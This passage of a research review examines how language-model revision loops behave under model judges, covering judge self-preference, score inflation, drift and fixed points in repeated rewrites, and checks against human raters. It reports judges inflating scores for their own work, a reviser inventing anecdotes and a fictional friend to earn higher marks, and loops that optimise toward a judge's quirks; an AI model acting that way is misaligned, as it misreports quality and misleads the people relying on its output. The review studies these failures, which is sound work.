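A judge may also rate a text differently if the prompt shows that the text has been refined. Ye and colleagues had models refine answers to 500 questions, and each judge scored the refined answer with and without its history. The history raised the average score by 2.2% for Claude 3.5, 1.7% for GPT-4-Turbo, 1.4% for Qwen2 and 1.2% for GLM-4. It lowered the score by 3.2% for GPT-4o and 5.5% for ChatGPT. These averages don't support Ye and colleagues' claim that judges consistently scored refined answers higher.

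The effects are small. Claude 3.5's average score, for example, rose from 7.51 to 7.68. The history also included the original answer, so a judge might have scored the refined answer higher because of the contrast with a weaker one rather than the information that it had been refined. Showing a judge a single refinement is also a milder test than showing it a conversation with many earlier drafts.

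### Self-preference

In the same study, five of the six judges scored their own answers 4 to 9% higher than the other judges did, while ChatGPT scored its own 17% lower. These figures mix self-preference with general leniency, because a judge that scores every answer generously would also score its own higher than other judges do. They also don't measure whether a judge's own answers were better.

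Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, addressed the second problem with tasks that have known answers, namely maths problems, factual questions and short programs. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote each answer. To separate justified preferences from harmful ones, Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

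Much of the self-preference was justified. When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. On the other two tasks, it was correct 81–89% of the time. Models that were better at a task were generally also better at judging it.

But when the largest Qwen model's own answer was wrong and the other one was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases in maths and 73% on factual questions. Both results can hold because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose that in 100 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one, the judge's own answer is right 95 times, and that it chooses its own answer in 90 of those 95 cases and in 4 of the other 5. Then 90 of its 94 choices in its own favour (96%) are justified, although it misses four of its five mistakes.

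Models may prefer their own wrong answers because they believe them, not because they favour their own work. If so, they would probably also prefer the same answers when another model had written them, but Chen and colleagues did not test for this. Either way, a model that judges its own revisions is likely to approve the mistakes that most need correcting. Reasoning before the verdict helped, and models trained to reason at length were the least likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

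### Judging work that has no right answer

These tests need either known answers or versions of a text with much the same content, and many tasks people might give to a revision loop have neither. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that the researchers had given with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

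The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions. Afterwards, they agreed on 68% of confident scores, without the filter for large differences in score. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people in different discussion pairs, so the rise can't simply be due to people giving way to their partners. Some of it may come from counting only confident scores.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may have been little better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of it. Small differences between models mean little with so few pairs, but models with greater general ability were not clearly better judges on this test.

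When two proposals responded to the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that responded to different questions, at 69%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used little reasoning and had no web search, so both might do better with more effort.

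Choosing between two research proposals may be harder than noticing that a revised proposal has fixed an obvious gap. But if a judge can barely tell good work from bad, its quirks will more strongly influence which draft it prefers.

### From one comparison to many rounds

A one-off test can show that a judge prefers, say, a padded answer to a plain one, but not whether repeated revision would exploit and amplify that preference. The reviser might never try padding, or it might improve the content so much that a little padding does no harm. The judge's preference might also fade or reverse as the text grows. When Ye and colleagues made answers longer without improving them, some judges rated them higher and others rated them lower. A test at twice the original length is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would rate a draft that has grown tenfold.

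Revision could also make a quirk more harmful than a one-off test suggests. Li and colleagues ran their judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with known right answers, and on JudgeBench-Pro, whose developers had written biases into similar pairs to mislead judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the right answer in both orders of presentation for 66% of the ordinary pairs but only 16% of the biased ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87% to 71%. Many rounds of selection by the judge may produce misleading text even though a reviser doesn't usually set out to mislead the judge.

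## What happens when a model rewrites a text repeatedly with no score to chase

Running a revision loop without a judge shows how much the reviser changes a text by itself.

### Conference abstracts revised ten times

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning ten times each. Each time, they gave the model the paper's title, the latest version of the abstract and the same instructions to improve the clarity, coherence, conciseness and scientific writing while keeping all the content. They did this once with the model's default randomness and once at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word.

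At temperature 0, the first rewrite changed 5.9% of the average abstract and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a fixed point, where a rewrite changes nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average. With default randomness, 94% of the abstracts reached a fixed point, after 4.7 rounds on average, but they did not always stay there. The tenth rewrite still changed 44% of the abstracts, though usually slightly. Even at temperature 0, the tenth rewrite changed 8% of them, presumably because the service that runs the model doesn't always return the same output for the same input.

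With default randomness, the average change followed a simple curve,

Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where Δ_t is the share of the text that changes between version t and version t + 1. The curve gives changes of 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% for the first four rewrites and levels off at 0.7%. The fit is close (R² = 0.99), but a curve with three adjustable numbers has a good chance of fitting ten averages closely, and individual abstracts may have followed other paths.

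Wu and colleagues also revised 15 abstracts from the 2020 conference, which predates ChatGPT. The first rewrite changed more of the text in these abstracts (7.6%), and they took 3.0 rounds to reach an exact fixed point, compared with 2.6 for the recent ones. Recent abstracts may already be closer to the model's preferred style because their authors used similar models, but 15 abstracts are too few to establish this.

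The model was told to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary synonyms, which probably made the texts settle faster. A vaguer request to "improve this" might have kept the abstracts changing for longer.

There is much less evidence that the abstracts got better. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, the first rewrite and the tenth for ten of the abstracts revised at temperature 0. It chose the tenth version every time and gave these average scores out of 5:

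| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Tenth rewrite | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

No people rated the abstracts, and the judge scored the same qualities the instructions asked for. The later gains are also suspiciously large. At temperature 0, the typical abstract hardly changed after the first rewrite or two, yet its style score rose from 4.1 to 5.0. A few well-chosen cuts might explain this, but so might a bias toward whichever version came last, and Wu and colleagues don't mention shuffling the versions. The perfect fidelity scores are only mildly reassuring, since even strong judges can miss a dropped qualification.

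With these instructions, GPT-5.5 soon stops changing an abstract, and one other model rates the result favorably. Researchers might like the revised abstracts too, but none have been asked to rate them.

### When to stop

Wu and colleagues suggest using the size of the edits to decide when to stop. Their rule ends the loop once the text meets their test for an approximate fixed point. The abstracts met it after an average of 1.4 rounds at temperature 0 and 2.4 rounds with default randomness.

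In a follow-up, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, propose stopping when most of the remaining change is random. They assume that each round brings a draft closer to some preferred text x*, apart from a little noise:

E[d(x_{t+1}, x*)] ≤ ρ d(x_t, x*) + σ

Here E is the average over random runs, d is the distance between two texts, ρ (less than 1) is the share of the distance that remains after each round, and σ is the noise. The distance shrinks until it is at most about σ / (1 − ρ). The fitted curve gives an estimate for ρ of about 0.4. The shrinking part of the curve drops below the 0.7% floor at the fourth rewrite, so by this rule there would be little point in rewriting further.

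Rules like these save money, but they measure only change, not quality.

The follow-up also notes that shrinking edits in single runs don't show that different drafts are converging on one preferred text. Two cover letters for the same job could each stop changing after three rounds and remain as different as they were at the start. Testing for convergence would require revising several drafts of the same text and measuring whether the distances between them shrink, which the experiment on abstracts did not do.

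### Paraphrasing in circles

Repeated revision can also settle into a cycle instead of a single stable text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. The models mostly alternated between two wordings of a sentence, even though others were possible. In a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in the seventh version, a "protection" in the eighth and a "safeguard" again in the ninth.

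Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two steps earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. The models probably return to earlier wording because a paraphrase has to differ from its input, and the version before that input is always an acceptable answer. When the model also had to avoid that earlier version, it fell into cycles of three.

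Polishing a paragraph, which is closer to ordinary revision, scored 0.86. This doesn't prove that the text alternated, because versions two steps apart are also similar when the text barely changes. Still, cycles are a problem for rules that stop the loop once the edits become small. If each rewrite swaps a tenth of the words and the next swaps them back, the edits never shrink. Comparing each version with the previous two or three would catch this. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes similar behaviour in code, which alternated between a few variants under some prompts.

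Randomness in word choice can keep a text changing for much longer. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that when models always chose the most probable next word, rephrased sentences soon stopped changing or began repeating in short cycles. But when GPT-4o-mini rephrased 450 sentences 500 times each with ordinary randomness, about 70% of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds.

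The difference between this result and the quick convergence of the abstracts may come from how the two experiments were set up. Geng and colleagues told the model to rephrase and counted any difference in wording as a new sentence, while Wu and colleagues told it to avoid needless changes and tolerated small ones. Even when told to rephrase, the model often repeated itself. Geng and colleagues estimated that a typical chain spent 62 to 74% of its time on ten or so recurring sentences.

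### What the texts drift towards

The end point depends partly on the model. Geng and colleagues gave two models the sentence "We begin with a prologue" to rewrite repeatedly. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins".

An older study measured this drift across many texts. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 rewrites. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For length, positivity, reading difficulty and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), they then fitted a line,

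final value = a + s × initial value

If s is 0, every text ends at the same value. If s is close to 1, the differences between the starting texts survive. The strength of the attraction is defined as 1 − s, and its position as a / (1 − s). For text length, suppose a is 400 characters and s is 0.2. Texts of 100 and 1,000 characters would then end at 420 (400 + 0.2 × 100) and 600 (400 + 0.2 × 1,000), and further chains would bring both closer to the attraction's position, 500.

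Texts converged more under looser instructions, most when the model had to continue them and least when it had to rephrase them. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing, but under the instruction to rephrase, the texts largely kept their original mix of positive and negative sentiment. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer, so not every model lengthens text by default when revising. These models are old, and newer ones may change length in a different direction, but the method would work just as well on them.

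*Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that instructions had a similar effect in multi-turn prompting. When the requests for improvement were vague, quality often levelled off or fell after a few turns, as the model repeated ideas or made code longer without meaningfully changing it. Specific requests reliably changed the aspect of the output they named.

The text's meaning also drifts. Wang and colleagues quote a paragraph whose author calls Australia the best country in the world. After a model paraphrases the paragraph seven times, that claim becomes "one of the most remarkable places on Earth".

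Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, recorded worse losses when small models translated texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it had become a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. Translation through French did much less damage. Models also lost facts when simply rephrasing texts, despite instructions to preserve the full meaning. Low temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the losses. At a temperature near 0, texts translated through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised with those early errors still in place.

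Larger models make subtler errors, but they make them even in a single pass. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the essays and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions changed the essays' meaning a little, in varied directions. The models changed it more, and all three moved the essays in the same direction. GPT-5-mini did so even when told to make only minimal edits. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits".

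### Adding an acceptance step

Refine-n-Judge compares rewriting with and without a judge. Without a judge, every rewrite replaced the last, and the results were erratic. The ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons, and the fifth beat the second in 33%. When a judge had to approve each rewrite, the first rewrite beat the original 94% of the time and the fourth beat it every time.

No people took part in these comparisons. A perfect record would mean little if it came from the judge that approved the answers, because that judge had already preferred each answer to the one before. The evaluator was probably GPT-4 instead, but the paper does not confirm this. Cayir and colleagues say that GPT-4 did the evaluating unless they specify otherwise, and they name no other evaluator for these win rates.

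Even if it was GPT-4, the 100% figure makes the acceptance step look better than it is, because a fourth rewrite exists only if the judge approved four in a row. In the largest dataset, most questions got only one or two approved rewrites. So the fourth rewrites come from the questions on which revision went best, while the version without a judge produces a fourth rewrite for every question.

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 favored neither method after one or two rewrites, but with more rewrites it chose the loop with a judge in up to 72.5% of cases. This is better evidence that unchecked rewriting eventually does harm, at least as judged by GPT-4.

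The only evidence that answers grow longer without a judge is a single worked example, a one-sentence description of summer. In another test, Cayir and colleagues started the full loop with deliberately padded answers, and these became 52% shorter. This shows that a loop can shorten a text that starts out too long, but the judge's criteria included conciseness, so we can't tell what the reviser would have done alone.

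The judge also became less consistent towards the end of the loop. When Cayir and colleagues repeated each comparison ten times in random order, the judge always preferred the first rewrite to the original. Its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four rewrites, and to nearly 50% for the choice that had ended the loop. The loop therefore tends to stop when the judge can no longer tell the versions apart. The versions may be equally good by then, or differ in ways the judge doesn't detect.

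### Separating the reviser's habits from the judge's

Models have writing habits distinctive enough to identify them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five models wrote a text with 97.1% accuracy. Traces of the first model can also survive rewriting by another. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified which of seven models wrote a passage on financial risk 98.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after a different model paraphrased the passages, well above the 14% expected from guessing. A classifier also trained on rewritten passages was right more than 99% of the time.

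An experiment on revision should therefore give every reviser the same starting drafts, or its results won't separate the reviser's habits from the drafter's. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) does this and also keeps the feedback the same across revisers.

To separate revisers from judges, an experimenter can cross them, running every reviser with every judge and also with none. Suppose the cover letters have these average lengths after ten rounds:

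| | No judge | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviser A | 300 words | 400 words | 310 words |
| Reviser B | 200 words | 300 words | 210 words |

Reviser A writes 100 words more than reviser B in every column, so that difference comes from the revisers. Judge X adds 100 words with either reviser, so that increase comes from the judge. If judge X lengthened only reviser A's letters, the increase would come from the combination of A and X. Perhaps A follows X's comments more closely, or B never writes the longer versions that X would accept. A judge that only accepts or rejects can't select a feature the reviser never produces.

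Each cell needs several runs, because random variation could produce differences of this kind. It also needs both short and long starting drafts. If letters of 100 and 600 words both end near 300, the loop is pulling them towards a particular length. If they end at 200 and 700, it is adding 100 words to each draft. The line that Perez and colleagues fitted can distinguish these cases, and comparing its slope across the cells would show whether a judge strengthens the pull or changes the length it pulls towards.

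Crossing models will not reveal a habit that they all share. Wang and colleagues switched between four models during paraphrasing, and the two-step cycles persisted. In Armstrong's tests, paraphrasing hid much of the evidence of which model had written a passage, but a classifier could still separate machine-written passages from human ones almost perfectly. The human passages were extracts from company reports and the machine ones were summaries, which may have made them easier to separate. If every cover letter in the table ended with a paragraph on lifelong learning, the experimenter would need to add a row for human editors who worked from the same drafts and instructions, with no judge. Their letters would show whether the task itself calls for such a paragraph or whether the models share a tendency to add one.

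## Experiments that compare the judge's score with human ratings

Researchers can test whether readers like what a revision loop produces by having people rate successive drafts without knowing their order, then comparing those ratings with the judge's. Few have done this. The most careful experiment, from 2024, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now outdated, and nobody seems to have repeated it with better models.

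### Essays revised in conversation with the judge

Pan and colleagues took 23 personal essays written by people for college applications and put each through five revisions. In every round, the judge commented on the essay and gave it marks out of 10 for style, depth, details and conventions (grammar and punctuation), plus an overall mark. The reviser then edited the essay in response. The same model played both parts under different prompts. Pan and colleagues also varied whether each part could see one or three rounds of the earlier conversation. This gave four settings and 92 chains of drafts for each model.

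The 23 annotators were all native English speakers who had studied or taught a humanities subject, and three of them rated each essay using the judge's rubric. Annotators saw one essay at a time, without the comments, and never rated two drafts from the same chain, so they couldn't give a draft credit for following advice or for being the latest.

GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks, but GPT-3.5 rated the revised essays much higher than the annotators did. At the last revision, the human ratings fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Conventions was the only one of the four items on which both sets of ratings kept rising. On the other three, human ratings levelled off after one revision or dropped in the last few. GPT-4's marks were also inflated, but less so. Human ratings lagged behind GPT-4's in the middle rounds and then rose, so the two sets of ratings did not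 move in opposite directions.

It makes sense that conventions held up best. Once a reviser has corrected all of an essay's grammatical errors, it has little left to overdo in the grammar, but it can always add another reflection or metaphor.

The prompts also kept revision going after an editor might have stopped. They required the judge to suggest improvements even if the essay was good, and required the reviser to change something. There was no run without a judge, so the late fall in human ratings may have come from forced rewriting as much as from the judge's preferences.

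One of the published GPT-4 chains begins with a short essay on happiness that contains no personal stories. After the judge's feedback called for some, the second revision added an invented account of a lonely semester at college, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. After feedback calling for more anecdotes, the third revision added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and every item scored 10. The original essay opened with "Everyone longs to be happy", while the fifth revision described people as being in "an incessant pursuit of the elusive butterfly of happiness".

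An admissions officer would object to the made-up friend, but the human raters couldn't have known she was made up. Blind ratings are a much better check than the judge's own score, but raters can't detect problems that aren't evident from the text.

### The same judge without the conversation

Pan and colleagues' offline judge, a fresh copy of the model that saw only the current essay, gave GPT-3.5's essays scores close to the human ratings. GPT-3.5 gave the inflated scores when it also saw the conversation.

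The gap between a judge and its human readers can be split into two parts:

S − H = (S − F) + (F − H)

Here S is the judge's score during the conversation, F is the score from a fresh copy of the judge, and H is the human rating. S − F is the effect of the conversation, and F − H is the error the judge makes even without seeing the conversation. If the cover letter gets a 9 from its judge, 7.5 from a fresh copy and 7 from recruiters, the conversation accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points between the judge and the recruiters. In GPT-3.5's essays, the conversation accounted for most of the difference between the judge's score and the human rating.

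The four settings complicate the picture. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Earlier rounds the reviser saw | Earlier rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the scores are inflated because two copies of a model given the same conversation come to misread the rubric in the same way. This fits the table. If the judge were instead giving higher marks because it could see that the reviser had taken its advice, the judge that saw three earlier rounds should have inflated its marks regardless of what the reviser saw. Its marks were clearly inflated only when the reviser also saw three rounds. However, Pan and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, for example by pairing a reviser and a judge from different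 companies.

Chance may also have played a part. Each setting had only 23 chains, and a gap that is significant in one setting but not in another doesn't prove that the settings differ. Individual marks were also noisy. In the published GPT-3.5 chain, the third revision was identical to the second, despite the instruction to edit, but the judge lowered its mark for details from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. The longer conversation or randomness could explain the drop.

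The fresh copy's average score stayed close to the human average, but the human ratings hardly moved, so a judge that gave nearly every essay a 7 would have stayed close too. It would be stronger evidence if the fresh copy ranked the essays as people did.

This experiment is fairly indirect evidence on whether revision converges on a fixed judge's quirks, because the clearest divergence arose with a judge whose view of the task changed from round to round. The experiment shows that a judge's score can diverge from human ratings within five revisions, but not that a stable quirk caused the divergence.

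The experiment also doesn't show that fixed judges avoid the problem, because the judge that wrote the comments had some history in all four settings. The fresh copy only scored essays that the reviser had written for the other judge. A reviser that followed the fresh copy's advice for five rounds might have found its weaknesses too.

### Translations judged without any history

*Pride and Prejudice*, another experiment with older models, comes closer to that test. A model translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation and rewrote it, for up to ten rounds. It saw only the latest version each time, so the judge was fixed in the strict sense. A rewrite replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a better score. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error subtracted 5, down to a minimum score of −25.

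The study defines self-bias as the average difference between the model's score and the true quality,

Bias = (1/n) Σ (E[θ̂_i] − θ_i)

where θ̂_i is the model's score for text i, E[θ̂_i] is the average of that score over repeated ratings and θ_i is the score an accurate rater would give. A second measure, distance skewness, runs from 0, when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, to 1, when every error is the same size and in the same direction. It is useful because a few large overestimates and many small underestimates can average out to zero.

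To check the scores, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations before the first rewrite and after the tenth round. A perfect translation scores 0.

| Model | Human score, before → after | Own score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.9 → −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.6 → 0.0 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.9 → −0.7 |

All three models scored their final translations as almost perfect, but the student found no real improvement in any of them. GPT-4's bias rose from about 8 points to almost 15, and its skewness from 0.45 to 0.69. The judges' scores were badly wrong from the start, though, with GPT-3.5 overrating its first translations by nearly 20 points.

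One sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's first version described four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two rewrites, it still described "non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", and "he added" had changed to "he elaborated". The human score stayed at −11, but GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0.

In a further test, GPT-4 produced a much better translation of the same sentence when an outside scoring model gave it the location and severity of each error but no corrections. The scoring model had access to a correct translation. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1, so the weak point in this case was finding the errors. In practice, a judge rarely has access to a correct translation.

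The rule for accepting rewrites probably exaggerated the growth in bias, because it also allowed rewrites that scored high by chance, as in Hu and Tang's loops. This doesn't affect the human ratings, which stayed about the same.

The human evidence is limited to one rater, one language pair and two points in time. For the other translation tests, the study used BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. The translations became more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by another trained metric. Readers might value that, but fluent wording can also make a wrong translation more convincing.

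Bias can also grow while the work improves. When GPT-3.5 had to fit about 30 given words into a text, it included them all about 2% of the time at first and 20% by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own success rose much faster.

### What a fresh judge can detect

The two older experiments suggest a check that needs little compute and works for any loop whose judge sees earlier rounds. A new copy of the judge scores the first and last drafts without seeing the conversation, and the gain in its scores is compared with the gain in the log. This would have exposed most of the inflation in the scores of GPT-3.5's essays.

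In the translation experiment, rescoring with a fresh copy of the judge would have exposed only the part of the gain due to luck. The judge already read each version without its revision history and still missed what was wrong. A fresh copy has the same gaps in knowledge and the same lasting preferences, so a gain it confirms may still reflect a quirk.

For the same reason, keeping the judge's context fresh throughout the loop is sensible but not enough. A judge without history also can't tell when the reviser has undone an earlier correction. One compromise is to have a judge with the full history write the comments and a fresh judge give the scores.

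### Newer studies with human raters

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 follow human ratings through three or more rounds of revision, and there may be none that do so with a current language model and a fixed judge. Several newer studies address part of the question.

In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patent applications and revised them over four rounds. A separate judge scored five qualities out of 10, and each score was the average of five ratings. The reviser received the judge's report in one version of the loop and only a general request to improve the draft in the other. The table gives the judge's overall scores, averaged over nine inventions, for two levels of reasoning effort.

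| Reasoning effort | First draft | Round 4, without the report | Round 4, with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

About 70% of the gain at the lower effort, and half of it at the higher, came without any advice from the judge. Letting the reviser read the judge's report added about 0.4 points more. This further increase is the hardest to interpret, because the same judge wrote the criticism and scored the revision.

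A patent attorney independently scored 22 of the drafts. The attorney's overall scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the judge's, though the judge's were 1.85 points higher on average. Agreement was good on the figures (0.83) and fair on how fully the draft disclosed the invention (0.62). It was close to zero on the strength of the claims, which set out what the patent would legally protect (0.10), and on how well the draft would survive examination by a patent office (0.04). These correlations are imprecise because they come from one attorney and 22 drafts, and the analysis pooled the drafts instead of following them from round to round. The attorney might well have agreed with the reviser's 0.4-point gain if it came from better figures, but there is little reason to trust the gain if it came from higher scores for the claims.

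The judge also rated most of the AI drafts above those of a skilled human drafter, especially on disclosure and figures. Its scores exceeded the attorney's by the most on those two items, by 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, had models write children's stories that illustrate Persian proverbs. One model wrote a story, a second scored and criticised it, and a third revised it. In a blind comparison of 40 first and final drafts, all three annotators preferred the final drafts overall, which is good evidence that revision helped. But larger gains in the model judge's score did not clearly correspond to larger improvements in people's judgment (the correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.45).

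The study's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done much better in an earlier test. On a mixture of human stories and stories by GPT-4.1, its overall ratings agreed with the annotators' average at 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The difference may reflect the small sample, but it is also easier to rank a professional's story against a model's than to rank two drafts of the same story. Developers usually test a judge on texts from many sources, as Koike-Akino and colleagues did, and then use it to choose between drafts that differ by a few sentences. A high correlation in the test doesn't guarantee much about how well the judge will choose between such drafts.

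People did see steady progress in *DesignLab* (Yun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of presentation slides. Yun and colleagues trained one small model to flag badly designed elements and another to fix them, using finished slides that they had deliberately spoiled. The models alternated until the first flagged nothing more or they reached a limit. Thirty-two users rated the look of 45 slides before and after a revision. Ratings rose with each round and then levelled off, and most slides were finished within two rounds.

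The judge here was fixed, since it saw only the current slide, and there is no sign that its advice made the designs worse. This may be because the reviser was trained to restore slides that people had made, not to satisfy the judge. The judge also had limited influence. The loop started by marking every element for revision without consulting the judge, so for most slides the judge's advice can have shaped at most one revision.

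This judge could also find no flaws in a bad design. In tests with planted flaws, it caught about 70% of the spoiled colours and text but only 15% of the misplaced shapes. A slide could easily reach a fixed point with its layout still crooked. In this loop, the flaws the judge missed led to missed improvements rather than to harm.

### Revision guided by people

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, replaced the model judge with people. Finance professionals compared three AI-written answers to questions about companies, voted for the best and suggested improvements. A model then revised the winning answer once, using either a summary of the criticism or only the vote result. For 50 questions, 100 other professionals rated the original and both revisions side by side, without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of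 10, the revisions based on criticism averaged 7.33, and those based on votes averaged 7.29.

The gain was about half a point, and the original still had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions. This gives a rough idea of how much one round can achieve with good advice, but it isn't evidence about a model judge's quirks.

The weakest answers gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the losses to needless restructuring that made good answers less specific. These results match the prediction that revision helps weak drafts most and can harm good ones. But each question had only about ten raters, so regression to the mean must explain part of the pattern, and the correlation of −0.90 between starting quality and gain overstates the effect.

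Human raters can have quirks too. The revisions often changed tables and summaries, and Ling and colleagues acknowledge that showing answers side by side may draw raters' attention to appearance and discourage close reading.

### A larger model in place of human raters

Many recent studies use a second model instead of human raters to check the first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had a judge advise a model on one revision of its answers to medical and scientific questions. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the revised answers. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

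The grader took no part in the loop, so its score is a better check than the judge's own. The gains don't seem to come from preferences shared within one model family, because advice from a Qwen judge helped more in every comparison than advice from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the grader's family. But models from different families can share quirks, such as favouring thorough answers, and one round leaves little time for over-optimisation. Without human ratings, the study can't show whether readers would see the same improvement.

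The table lists what each study can say about whether the judge's score and the independent measure parted.

| Study | Rounds | Judge | Independent measure | Did the two part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 5 | Same model, with earlier rounds in view | Three blind ratings per essay | Yes, when reviser and judge saw equal history; otherwise no significant gap |
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 | 5 | Same model, with earlier rounds in view | Three blind ratings per essay | Partly; human ratings lagged, then rose |
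| *Pride and Prejudice* | 10 | Same model, latest version only | One human rater, before and after | Yes; human scores barely moved |
| Koike-Akino and colleagues | 4 | Separate judge with a rubric | One attorney, 22 drafts | Unknown from round to round |
| Habibzadeh and colleagues | First and final drafts compared | Model critic | Three blind annotators, 40 pairs | Not overall, but the judge's gains didn't clearly track human preference |
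| Yun and colleagues | Usually 1 or 2 | Separately trained model, current slide only | 32 users rating appearance | No sign of it |
| Ling and colleagues | 1 | Human professionals | 100 blind raters | No model score to compare |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Separate model with a rubric | A larger model, no people | Not tested with people |

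## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

When a task has a known answer, researchers can count how many wrong answers a revision corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. In many of these experiments, models review their own answers with no score to raise, so the results are mostly about how well a model revises and judges its own work.

### Self-correction in 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined reports that models could correct their own reasoning. In some earlier experiments, revision stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. Under this rule, a model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so even guessing raises its score. A model that gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right and then guesses among the three remaining options on the other 40 ends up with about 73 right.

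With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change an answer, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds. It kept most of its answers, but it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On common-sense questions, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4's accuracy in maths fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

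The wording of the request mattered too. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 2 to report serious problems with its answers, its accuracy in maths fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 58.0% after one round, though it dropped to 41.5% after a second. Asking a model to find problems probably encourages it to report some that aren't there.

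Huang and colleagues also reran the Self-Refine task of writing text that contains given keywords. With the original prompts, revision raised keyword coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a clearer first prompt, the model reached 81.8% before revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. So the original gain may have come from instructions that should have been in the first prompt.

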